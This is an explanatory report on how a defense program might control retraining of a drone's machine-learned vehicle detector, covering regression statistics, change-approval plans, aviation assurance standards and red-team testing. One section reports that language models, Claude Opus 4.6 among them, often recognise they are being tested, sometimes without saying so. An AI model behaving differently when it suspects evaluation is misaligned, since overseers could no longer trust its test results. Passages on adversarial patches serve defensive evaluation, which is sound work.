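The US military sorts engineering changes into major and minor, which older documents call Class I and Class II. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Engineering Change Proposals Utilizing DD Form 1692* gives the criteria. The Air Force Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015) turned these criteria into contract language because the industry standard for defense contracts defined only minor changes.

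A change is major if it meets any one of about two dozen criteria. A retrained detector meets several, since it affects performance, corrects deficiencies and requires the contractor to update drones already delivered. Minor changes cover only administrative matters and corrections to documents.

A retrained model might still never reach the government's board. A contractor that controls the detailed design decides for itself whether a change affects anything the government has approved. If it regards the weights as part of that design and expects the detector to stay above 90%, it could retrain without asking. The program office can prevent this by putting the hash of the weights file in a baseline that the government controls.

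In an engineering change proposal for a major change, the contractor describes the change and the reason for it. The contractor also lists the baselines affected, the alternatives it considered, the serial numbers of the units that will change, and the effects on performance, training, spare parts and cost. It then assigns a priority, and for an emergency it might ask for a technical decision within 48 hours.

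### Why engineers can't isolate the effects of retraining

A change needs only the verification named in its proposal, and this rule saves money when engineers can tell what to verify. The Department of Defense wants them to check that each new design element doesn't reduce performance below the specification. If an engineer corrects the drone's position formula, a comparison of the old and new code shows the altered lines, and a search finds every function that uses the result. The engineer then tests only those functions.

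A detector has no such boundary, because it uses the same weights for every picture. For example, a model with only two weights might score each object by multiplying the strength of its straight edges by 0.6 and the darkness of its shadow by 0.2, then adding the results. The drone would mark anything that scores at least 0.5.

| Object | Edges | Shadow | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
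|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanker | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.46 (missed) | 0.52 (found) |
| Shed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.48 (correctly ignored) | 0.56 (marked as a vehicle) |

The engineers retrain on the tanker alone. Suppose the loss is half the square of the gap between the tanker's score and 1. One training cycle at a learning rate of 0.2 then raises the weights to about 0.66 and 0.25. The detector now finds the tanker, but it also marks the shed, which was not in the new data. If the proposal had called only for tests on tankers, those tests would not have revealed this problem.

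Another department rule fits retraining better. When a program replaces a whole configuration item, the new item gets its own functional audit, and engineers normally retest some of the existing system with it installed. A program that manages the detector as a separate item could treat each retrained version as a new one. This would be thorough but would bring back most of the work that the narrower rule saves.

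### Comparing two versions on the same images

Suppose the contractor runs both versions on 1,000 independent images, each showing one vehicle. The old version finds 920 vehicles and the new one finds 940. The new version finds 50 vehicles that the old one missed, but misses 30 that the old one found.

McNemar's test uses only the 80 images on which the versions disagree:

(fixes − new errors)² ÷ (fixes + new errors) = (50 − 30)² ÷ 80 = 5.0

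If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a fix as a new error, and a result of 5.0 or more would occur about 3% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 1,000 images would be less sensitive, and the corresponding probability would be about 8%.

A board that saw only this result would probably approve the change. But suppose 100 of the images show snow.

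| Scenes | Images | Old version right | Fixes | New errors | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100 | 90 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| All others | 900 | 830 | 50 | 10 | 870 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 50 | 30 | 940 |

The retrained model's detection rate in snow has dropped from 90% to 70%. The old and new versions disagree on 20 snow cases, and the new version is wrong in all of them. If fixes and new errors were equally likely, 20 disagreements would all be fixes or all be new errors about twice in a million tries. The new version still meets the specification, which requires 90% overall and sets no minimum for snow.

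Whether the retrained model is better for a particular unit depends on the weather. Its detection rate is about 4.4 percentage points higher than the old version's outside snow and 20 points lower in snow, so it finds fewer vehicles overall wherever more than about 18% of scenes are snowy.

With only ten snow scenes, the same drop would mean two new errors and no fixes. When results change on two scenes, chance alone would produce that outcome half the time. The board should therefore ask for the number of scenes in each group as well as the result.

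### Research on new errors

A "negative flip" is researchers' term for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures negative flips as a share of all cases, which is 3% for the 1,000 images. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides by the new model's total errors, which gives 50%, because half of the new detector's 60 errors are negative flips. A contract that limits new errors should therefore state the denominator.

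In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both versions answered the same questions, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers counted how many questions the old version answered correctly but the new version got wrong.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Correct answers lost |
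|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |
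| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Programming (HumanEval) | +1.2 | 15 of 125 (12%) |

Some of the large losses on multiple-choice questions probably come from luck. A model that answers only a third of the questions correctly will have guessed some of those answers, and its successor won't repeat every lucky guess. Lucky guessing doesn't explain the losses in programming, where the models had to write code that passed tests. The updates were also bigger than a routine retraining of the drone's detector, so the detector's losses may well be smaller.

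Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which correct answers an update would turn wrong. On the general knowledge test, the old model's confidence predicted this fairly well. When they compared a lost answer with a kept one, the lost answer had the lower confidence 74% to 84% of the time. On the programming test, the figure was 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%, though each update lost fewer than 20 answers on that test. A contractor that checks only the drone's borderline detections could therefore miss many new errors.

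*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that confident and correct image classifications sometimes become errors after retraining because of misleading correlations in the data. The drone detector relies on such a correlation when it uses shadows. New errors are most likely when engineers add categories. Teaching the detector to label tankers separately would therefore deserve more scrutiny than adding photographs of trucks.

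A count of flips can also miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly, but a small deliberate change to the image can now fool it. If an enemy might paint vehicles to confuse the detector, the contractor should repeat any tests against such tricks after retraining.

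The software around the model also affects the number of regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. This is a reason to compare complete installed versions of the drone's software.

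Engineers can try to prevent new errors during training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes one method, which mixes the weights of the old and new models. If a weight is −0.0382 in one and −0.0350 in the other, an equal mixture uses −0.0366. This makes sense only for versions that share a starting point, because the neurons of separately trained models don't correspond. The mixture is a new model with its own hash, so the contractor has to test it separately.

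This research shows that a retrained model can have a better average and still make many new errors. None of it measured an aerial detector, so the board needs the contractor's own counts to know how many new errors there are.

### Choosing a level of review

The simplest policy is to treat every retraining as a major change. It follows the existing definitions, and the board reviews every version before soldiers use it. But if each version needs 180 test passes and the contractor retrains monthly, the program would have to fly 2,160 passes a year. The contractor would probably save up improvements for one large update, which would leave known faults in service longer and make the causes of new errors harder to find.

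The program could instead classify each retraining by how much it changes behavior. The contractor would run the old and new versions on scenes that government testers had withheld from it. If the new errors stayed within agreed limits in every group, the change would count as minor. This rule would have to be in the contract, because the usual definition of a minor change doesn't cover new weights.

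This points the board to the versions that behave differently, but only in situations the test scenes include. A set without tankers would not reveal a change in how the detector handles them. Small losses can also add up. If each version may lose one percentage point in snow compared with its predecessor, five retrainings could lose five points without breaking the rule. The contractor should therefore compare each version with the last one the board approved after a full test.

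A third policy is to approve a range of retrainings in advance, along with the tests each retrained model must pass. Medical regulators have developed this idea furthest.

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and the agency finalized its guidance for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

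Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. If a version fails one of the tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. For example, the plan for software that finds fractures in adults' X-rays might allow retraining on images from more hospitals, but extending the software to children would normally need a new application.

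A similar plan for the drone might look like this.

| Proposed change | Required evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| More photographs of the same vehicle types in the specified conditions | Comparison on 1,000 withheld scenes, with 100 in each of ten groups | The contractor installs the version if it passes, and notifies the board |
| New architecture or different starting weights | The same comparison and 180 test passes | The board |
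| A new vehicle category, or use at dusk | Evidence for a revised specification | The board, through a full change proposal |

The limits need some care, because tighter ones catch smaller losses but reject more good versions. Suppose the two versions disagree on ten of the 100 scenes in a group, and the plan rejects any version with a net loss of more than seven scenes. A new version that is as good as the old one would then fail in that group about 1% of the time, and in at least one of the ten groups about 10% of the time. The new detector's net loss of 20 in snow would be well over the limit.

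The strongest objection to these plans is that the board approves a test before anyone has seen the models it will be used to judge. If the test omits something, every later version can get it wrong without the board knowing. An enemy also has reason to look for such gaps, a problem that software for detecting broken bones doesn't face. A military plan should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, and the testers should keep adding new scenes.

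Parts of such a plan already exist in Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense requires operational test plans to specify when, how and how often developers train a model, and which regression tests (checks that nothing has become worse) each version needs. Program managers must also plan how to update a model as missions change. But the department's manual has no procedure for approving a range of future versions in advance, so a program manager who wants one has to write it into the program's contract and its board's rules.

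For routine retraining, an advance plan is the best of the three options because it lets the board spend its time designing a demanding test and reviewing changes that fall outside the plan. But the program should start with full board review, because it needs several retrainings to learn how many new errors are normal.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its digital and AI office to have vendors' newest models ready to deploy within 30 days of their public release. The department is to make the ability to meet this schedule a primary criterion when it buys models. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

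The 30-day target is for commercial models. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. The vehicle detector has no public release date, so the target doesn't apply to it directly. However, the strategy also calls for programs to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and a program manager could reasonably feel the same pressure.

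The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests excludes generative AI, so it has no test procedures for the models with the tightest schedule. Department policy requires functional audits, so the new board could presumably waive them. For major programs, the board can't waive the part of operational testing that statute requires.

According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay certainly has a downside. Suppose an enemy adopts new camouflage netting, and the old detector finds only 60% of the vehicles under it while a retrained one finds 90%. If the drones pass over 50 such vehicles a day, each day of review loses 15 detections, and a 60-day review loses 900. A board would be right to accept some new errors elsewhere to avoid that loss.

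But the result of the comparison depends on the update, and the strategy assumes the same result for every model. If a new version scores two points higher on average but 20 points lower in snow, a unit in snowy mountains is better off waiting.

Thirty days is also enough time for a serious test if the program has prepared for it. The drone can process 1,000 withheld scenes in under two minutes. At 20 passes a day, 180 test passes take nine days of flying. Most delays would come from collecting scenes, booking a test range and negotiating access to data, all of which the program can do before the new version arrives.

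### Rollback and retest triggers

No comparison finds every new error, so the program needs a way to return to the previous version. The Department of Defense tells its test organizations to support reverting to a prior version or a safer mode when a fielded system performs badly. To revert the drone, the unit needs the earlier version's whole inference stack and a signature the drone still accepts. The drone should accept only the one earlier version the board has named, because an attacker could otherwise install an old version with a known weakness.

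Rolling back to the old model also creates errors. Restoring the old detector would undo the 50 fixes, or 5.3% of what the new one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports a much larger imbalance for one pair of models. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 gave a regression rate of 6.7%, while rolling back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments. The board should decide in advance what would justify a rollback, and the unit should rehearse the procedure.

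Sheng and Lu tried keeping both models and sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old one. In three trials that used signals comparing the two versions to pick those questions, this repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips. But the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, so overall accuracy improved clearly in only one trial, by 1.8 percentage points. For the drone, a simple rule such as "use the old version over snow" might work better, if the drone can recognize snow reliably and has room for both models.

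Program managers also have to notice when something has gone wrong. The Department of Defense requires them to set criteria that trigger new operational testing after fielding, and to monitor changes in the design or environment. Some triggers for the drone are easy to define, such as a new camera, a new region, or the first report of an unfamiliar enemy vehicle.

A gradual loss of performance is harder to see, because operators can reject false marks but don't know which vehicles the drone missed. The unit could fly the drone over 20 of its own vehicles each week. A detector that finds 94% of them will miss five or more in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the rate falls to 70%, it will miss that many in about 76% of weeks. Five misses would be a sensible trigger for a retest, and the unit would usually notice the drop within a week or two of the first snow.

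### The evidence to require before a vote

The board should have the following in front of it:

- The hashes of the old and new versions, and a signed build record for the new one.
- The reason for retraining, and how many photographs the contractor added or removed for each condition.
- The number of fixes and new errors on withheld scenes, in total and for each group, with both versions running on the drone's own hardware.
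- The images behind the new errors, reviewed by someone who knows the mission.
- The number of versions the contractor tried before choosing this one.
- A comparison with the last version that passed a full test.
- The results of a rollback rehearsal, the retest triggers, and the name of the person responsible for watching them.

With this evidence, the board shouldn't approve the new detector for all 40 drones. It could approve it, by serial number, for drones in units that expect no snow before spring and leave the old version on the rest. Mechanics would have to support two versions for a few months while the contractor adds photographs of vehicles in snow and retrains the detector.

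## What evidence of behavior could replace evidence of design?

The control board mostly asks for behavioral evidence, such as counts of what the old and new detectors did with the same scenes. An auditor needs similar evidence when the program first accepts the detector, because there is no design to compare the detector with. Civil aviation regulators, a standards committee and safety researchers have each proposed what that evidence should contain, but they disagree about how far an auditor should look beyond the finished model to how engineers made it.

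### Six measured properties of the finished model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concentrates on the finished model. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats a trained model as a mathematical function and putting that function into software as traditional work. The new problem is showing that the function does its job. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six properties, listed by Bezzecchi and colleagues, that determine whether a model can reliably meet its requirements. The last column shows what a contractor might submit for the drone.

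| Property | The FAA's meaning | Possible evidence for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data behind the model | Distance between the detector's boxes and the boxes that people drew |
| Behavior | What the model outputs, both inside and outside its operating conditions | Results in daylight, and separate results at dusk and in fog |
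| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is in use | Nine misses in 180 new passes, which supports a miss rate below about 9% |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Of the marks that score about 0.9, the share that are on real vehicles |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Detections lost when engineers darken 500 photographs by ten brightness steps |
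| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Number of photographs in each cell of the domain coverage model |

This isn't the precision that testers report alongside recall, so a contract that uses the word should define it.

The FAA expects each applicant to write requirements for these properties and then show that the deployed system meets them. For the drone, such requirements would fill gaps in a specification that covers little besides expected error. But the evidence depends on what the applicant chooses to measure. The detector that relies on shadows could pass the sensitivity test in the table, because darkening a whole photograph leaves the shadows in place.

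Two of the definitions are awkward for an auditor. The FAA calls a model's output "intended behavior" within its operating conditions and "unintended behavior" outside them. The drone's specification covers overcast days, so the detector's misses on those days would count as intended behavior, and the auditor would have to look for them under expected error. Data completeness is a property of the photographs, so nobody can establish it by measuring the delivered model.

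### Learning assurance

EASA also wants evidence about the data and the training. It uses the term learning assurance for the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished model must also meet its requirements, tolerate disturbances and generalize, which means performing well on inputs that were not in its training data.

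An auditor would receive the developer's data requirements, including those for label accuracy, and the results of checking them. The auditor would also receive evidence of the model's performance on independent datasets and in adverse conditions. Developers would provide one explanation of the model's outputs for engineers and auditors and another for users. Where developers can't fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

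EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. A textbook formula shows why this is difficult. Suppose training picks one model out of N possible models, using n independent examples. With 95% confidence,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + 3) ÷ 2n]

The drone's detector has 25 million weights of 32 bits each, so N is 2 to the power of 800 million, and ln N is about 555 million. With 30,000 photographs, the square root is about 96. The formula therefore limits the error rate to 9,600%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

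A separate test avoids the problem, because if the contractor chooses one version before seeing the test data, N is 1 and ln N is zero. With 1,000 independent vehicles, the square root falls to 0.039, so the true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured error. Researchers have found tighter formulas for trained networks, but for now an ordinary test gives the drone's auditor a more useful number. EASA expects developers to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis.

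Evidence about data has a similar weakness. In slides on MLEAP, a research project that supports EASA's guidance, the agency notes a lack of tools designed to check whether data are complete and representative. A developer can document its photographs thoroughly and still have no accepted way to show that they are sufficient.

On this evidence, EASA will at first approve only models that developers train on labeled examples before installation, and only below Levels A and B. It also does not assign a network a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

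### The dispute over ED-324

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has built learning assurance into its draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. According to the two organizations, the first edition leaves out information security and human factors and applies only to models that stop learning before they enter service.

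The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. The group plans a report on security concerns for the same date and separate reports on use cases and reinforcement learning for mid-2027. Until ED-324 is published, a program office that wants to use the draft's methods has to write them into its own contract.

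The FAA takes part in standards work on machine learning but has criticized this draft for emphasizing the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025) explains the reasoning from inside the agency. A component's requirements come from the larger system and don't depend on how a developer builds the component, so verification shouldn't either. The drone has to find 90% of vehicles whether its detector is a neural network or a set of handwritten rules.

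The FAA's position has more in its favor. A contractor can follow every step of a good process and still deliver a poor detector, as the one that photographed a base without fuel tankers could have. A program office that buys a commercial model may have no access to its training records, but it can still test the model. AIA, the US aerospace trade association, similarly wants systems that perform equivalent functions to meet the same safety requirements, however engineers implement them.

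The first argument for ED-324 is that testers can try only a sample of inputs, and someone who knows what is in the training data can often guess where the untested failures are. Aviation already relies on evidence about development for conventional software, partly because no practical test can demonstrate the lowest failure rates it requires. ED-324 would extend this approach, which regulators already know, to machine-learned software.

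Interpreting test results also requires process records. The functional auditor rejected the drone's 92% score because the frames came from only 30 passes and the contractor had used those same frames to pick the best of six versions. The auditor learned this from flight logs and the test report, since retesting the model on the same frames would only have reproduced the 92%.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The committee describes its draft as performance-based, with safety depending on how well the model performs against set thresholds, and the FAA includes data completeness among its six properties. They still disagree about which should prevail when evidence of design and evidence of behavior conflict.

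Measured results should decide the outcome of a functional audit, because the specification describes what the item does. Process records should determine how far those results can be trusted. A detector that finds 85% of vehicles fails if the specification requires more, however good the contractor's records are. If the contractor reports 95% but can't show that the test scenes were separate from the training data, the requirement remains unverified.

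EASA's main worry about ED-324 is timing, because the agency wanted the standard to support its rulemaking. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was already moving toward requirements for particular parts of aviation.

### The Collins cruise-altitude network

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a network to suggest cruising altitudes, is the clearest case of a regulator and a company agreeing on such evidence. It is at Level D because the pilot always decides whether to follow the suggestion.

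Collins chose an easy function on purpose. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said on a panel that the network added no new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The company worked with the FAA for more than a year. Ford said that Collins verifies a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, and that the network no longer changes once engineers have trained and verified it.

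Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the evidence. The company began with a white paper that covered

- the network's architecture, intended use and operating conditions;
- the training datasets, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings used in training;
- test results on the network's accuracy and reliability, and on whether it met the requirements for an advisory function.

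The FAA reviewed this material under its existing rules. It normally handles novel questions through an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how the applicant will show that a product complies. The two sides agreed on a means of compliance for the network in an approved issue paper under special project number SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment.

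Collins still had to provide the usual assurance even though the network was inside a larger piece of software. The evidence combined the two approaches in the ED-324 dispute, because the white paper described both the training and the results. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the categories of evidence but give no error rates or sample sizes, so another company can copy the outline but not the thresholds.

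### From a cruise altitude to a weapon

Collins and the FAA agreed in writing on the evidence before the company relied on it, which left less to argue about once the results were in. A military program office could do the same by using the verification section of the specification to set the threshold, the test conditions and the records that the contractor must hand over.

Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that DO-178C's configuration management objectives are largely independent of the technology, so a developer can meet them for a trained model at any software level. Their doubts about Levels A to C concern traceability and verification.

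The technical evidence is harder to transfer. Collins had a conventional algorithm that computes the right answer, so it could generate as many correct examples as it needed. The drone's contractor has to collect examples by sending out vehicles and recording where they are. A pilot can also compare a suggested altitude with the flight plan and reject it. The drone's operator can reject a mark on a shed, but cannot correct the detector when it misses a tank.

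The civil levels are also a poor guide for a weapon, since they grade a failure only by its effect on aircraft safety. The FAA says Level D may be appropriate on some small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could cause a loss of control. A program office should therefore decide how much evidence to require based on what soldiers do with the output. It might need less evidence about false marks if an artillery crew fires only after an analyst has confirmed the target on video than if the crew fires on the mark alone.

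Civil aviation offers little yet for the more demanding cases. In 2024 the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical trained models within three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Assurance cases

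An auditor who receives test scores, data records and training logs still has to decide whether they justify accepting the detector. In an assurance case, the developer has to explain in writing why they do. The developer starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each.

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, and the ED-324 committee drew on it. In its six stages, engineers set the scope of the case, write safety requirements for the model, then produce evidence on the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage has an argument template that engineers fill in for their own system. The developers don't see the data used for the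 final verification.

Part of an assurance case for the drone might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A 90% detection rate in daylight is what the unit needs | Mission analysis and interviews with operators | The unit often flies at dusk |
| The data cover the operating conditions | Photographs per cell, with cells that an outside expert reviewed | There are no fuel tankers |
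| The approved version meets the requirement | No more than 11 misses in 180 new passes | The contractor had seen the test scenes |
| The installed version behaves like the tested one | Comparison on 2,000 reference photographs | Mechanics have since installed a new driver |

A functional audit takes the specification as given, so the first claim is outside its scope. Writing the claim down at least makes somebody responsible for defending it. After acceptance, the program office can also use the last column to see which claim is no longer supported if mechanics install a new driver, and repeat only that comparison.

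The FAA and NASA are studying a simpler structure that they call overarching properties, in which a developer argues that a product has intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the defined behavior is what users want, correctness means that the product does what the definition requires, and innocuity means that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity concerns the old problem of code that no requirement calls for, and the FAA considers it the largest challenge for AI. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the three properties to a network at Level A, but as research, not guidance for applicants.

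The best-known failure of an assurance case is military. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The contractor and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed the aircraft's safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of reassurance.

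A developer of a trained model faces the same temptation and can give in to it more easily, because almost any good test score can support a claim that the model is safe. The program office could reduce the problem by paying a separate team to fill in the last column of the table. That team would get credit for finding a missing type of vehicle, while the same discovery would delay the contractor's own engineers.

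### Use in defense so far

British defense policy comes closest to requiring this kind of argument for AI. The Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, already calls for a safety case. In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive on how staff must apply its ethical principles for AI. The directive covers a system's whole life, from planning and requirements through data, testing and use. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI.

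JSP 936 specifies what a project team should consider and who is accountable. The team still chooses its own metrics and thresholds, so a British auditor would face the same questions about sample size and subgroups as an American one.

The US X-62A program has relied on evidence of behavior in flight. The Air Force and the research agency DARPA used the aircraft, a modified F-16, to test combat maneuvers by trained models. The team developed the models in simulation and then flew them 21 times from December 2022, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the aircraft flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, but DARPA reported in 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights.

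The X-62A is a good precedent for approving tests in small steps, but a weak one for accepting a finished weapon. Its team could move from simulation to flight, and from one version to the next, mainly because of how the models behaved. But the team was approving only the next test flight, with a pilot aboard to correct any mistake. A program office that accepts 40 drones needs evidence that covers years of use by people who didn't build them.

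### Equal scores, different behavior

All these proposals rely on test scores, but two models with the same score can behave very differently outside the tests. Suppose 3% of the drone's test scenes are overcast.

| Detector | Sunny scenes | Overcast scenes | Test score | Score where half the scenes are overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on shadows | 95% | 40% | About 93% | About 68% |
| Relies on the vehicle's shape | 93.5% | 91% | About 93% | About 92% |

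The contractor can't tell from the overall score which detector it has. Training could have produced either one, because both fit the photographs equally well.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained many copies of the same image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost identical scores on the standard test, but their scores varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions of the images. The researchers found similar differences in medical models, including ones that screen photographs of the eye, when the pictures came from an unfamiliar type of camera.

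Later studies found more mixed results. Miller, Taori and colleagues compared a wide range of models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and found that those with better scores on the usual test generally did better in new conditions too. That supports using a test score to reject a poor detector, but it doesn't help an auditor choose between two detectors that both score 93%. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) also found real datasets on which models with higher test scores sometimes do worse in new conditions.

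Auditors could distinguish the two detectors in the table by scoring the overcast scenes separately, but only if someone thinks to check cloud cover. They would also like a warning about conditions that nobody has listed.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that the rate at which pairs of models agree on new data often tracks their accuracy on that data. Agreement can be measured without labels, so the drone's contractor could train five detectors with different seeds and run them all on recent pictures from the unit. If pairs of detectors agreed on 95% of objects in the test scenes but only 75% in the unit's pictures, the program office would know that the test score probably doesn't apply to those pictures. This check is only partial, because if all five detectors had learned to rely on shadows, they could agree and all be wrong.

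### Changing conditions and enemies who adapt

A test result applies to the conditions at the time of the test, and those change. The FAA expects the developer of a fixed model to consider the full range of conditions over the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the program for monitoring aircraft in service deals with the change, as it would for any other system.

Separate scores for each condition make some changes easy to handle. If the shadow-reliant detector moves to a region where 30% of scenes are overcast, its expected detection rate is

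0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%

The program office can calculate this before the first flight and decide not to deploy the detector. It can't do so for snow if nobody tested the detector in snow. At best, a runtime monitor might flag the images as unfamiliar.

An enemy can also invalidate the statistics of a functional audit, which assume that the vehicles tested resemble a sample of those in the field. Unlike the weather, an enemy can study the detector and choose whatever makes it fail. If a fifth of the enemy's vehicles carry a pattern that cuts the detection rate from 93% to 30%, the overall rate falls to about 80%. The audit's 95% confidence doesn't account for this drop, because it applied only to vehicles without the pattern.

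Such patterns exist for detectors like the drone's. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues designed patches by computer, printed them, and placed them on or around real cars. The patches made a detector much less effective on aerial images. They also found that lighting, weather and distance make such attacks harder, so a patch that works in a car park may fail from 600 meters.

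Testing the detector against known patches is weak evidence that it will resist new ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 of the published defenses they examined by designing an attack for each, although the defenses' inventors had tested them against attacks. The drone's program office should therefore hire a team of attackers, give them the weights, and let them adapt their attacks to the detector. The office could then report, for example, that four people with six weeks and full access reduced the detection rate to 55%. A commander can compare that team's effort with the effort an enemy is likely to make, though an enemy could reduce the rate further.

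Civil standards won't cover security soon, since the first edition of ED-324 excludes it. Security is the largest difference between accepting a detector for an airliner and accepting one for a reconnaissance drone.

### Models that suspect a test

A vehicle detector processes a test photograph the same way as any other, but a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested.

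The finding means that some test results come from cases in which a model suspected that someone was checking. It doesn't show that the models behave worse without that suspicion. But a functional audit assumes that an item works the same way in service as it does during a test, and for this kind of model an auditor would need evidence of that.

Setting aside the cases in which the model says it may be in a test leaves less evidence. Suppose a program adds a language model to the drone's ground station to summarize reports, and the model never hides a detection from the operator in 500 test scenarios. If it says it may be in a test in 400 of them, only 100 remain. No failures in 100 independent trials show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, whereas no failures in 500 would put it below 0.6%. The 100 may not be typical either, because a model can recognize a test without saying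 so, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

Testers can improve their tests by drawing scenarios from real operations, with genuine reports and the same software that soldiers use. They can also check a sample of the model's summaries in service against the original detections. An auditor should ask for the share of test cases in which the model generated text suggesting it might be in a test, and for separate results for those cases and for the rest. If the contractor didn't record this, the auditor can't tell how far the results apply to ordinary use.

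## Can conventional code around the model carry the requirement?

For some requirements, a program office can rely much less on evidence about the model. If conventional code stops a bad output before it does harm, auditors can check that code with the usual reviews and traces. This approach, called runtime assurance, works well for a minimum altitude, which a short formula can express, but it does very little for the drone's 90% detection rate.

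### Monitor, backup and switch

The usual design, called Simplex, has four parts. A learned component does the main job, such as steering an aircraft. A simpler backup can do less but keeps the aircraft safe. A monitor checks many times a second whether the backup could still recover if it took over. When recovery is about to become impossible, a switch gives the backup control.

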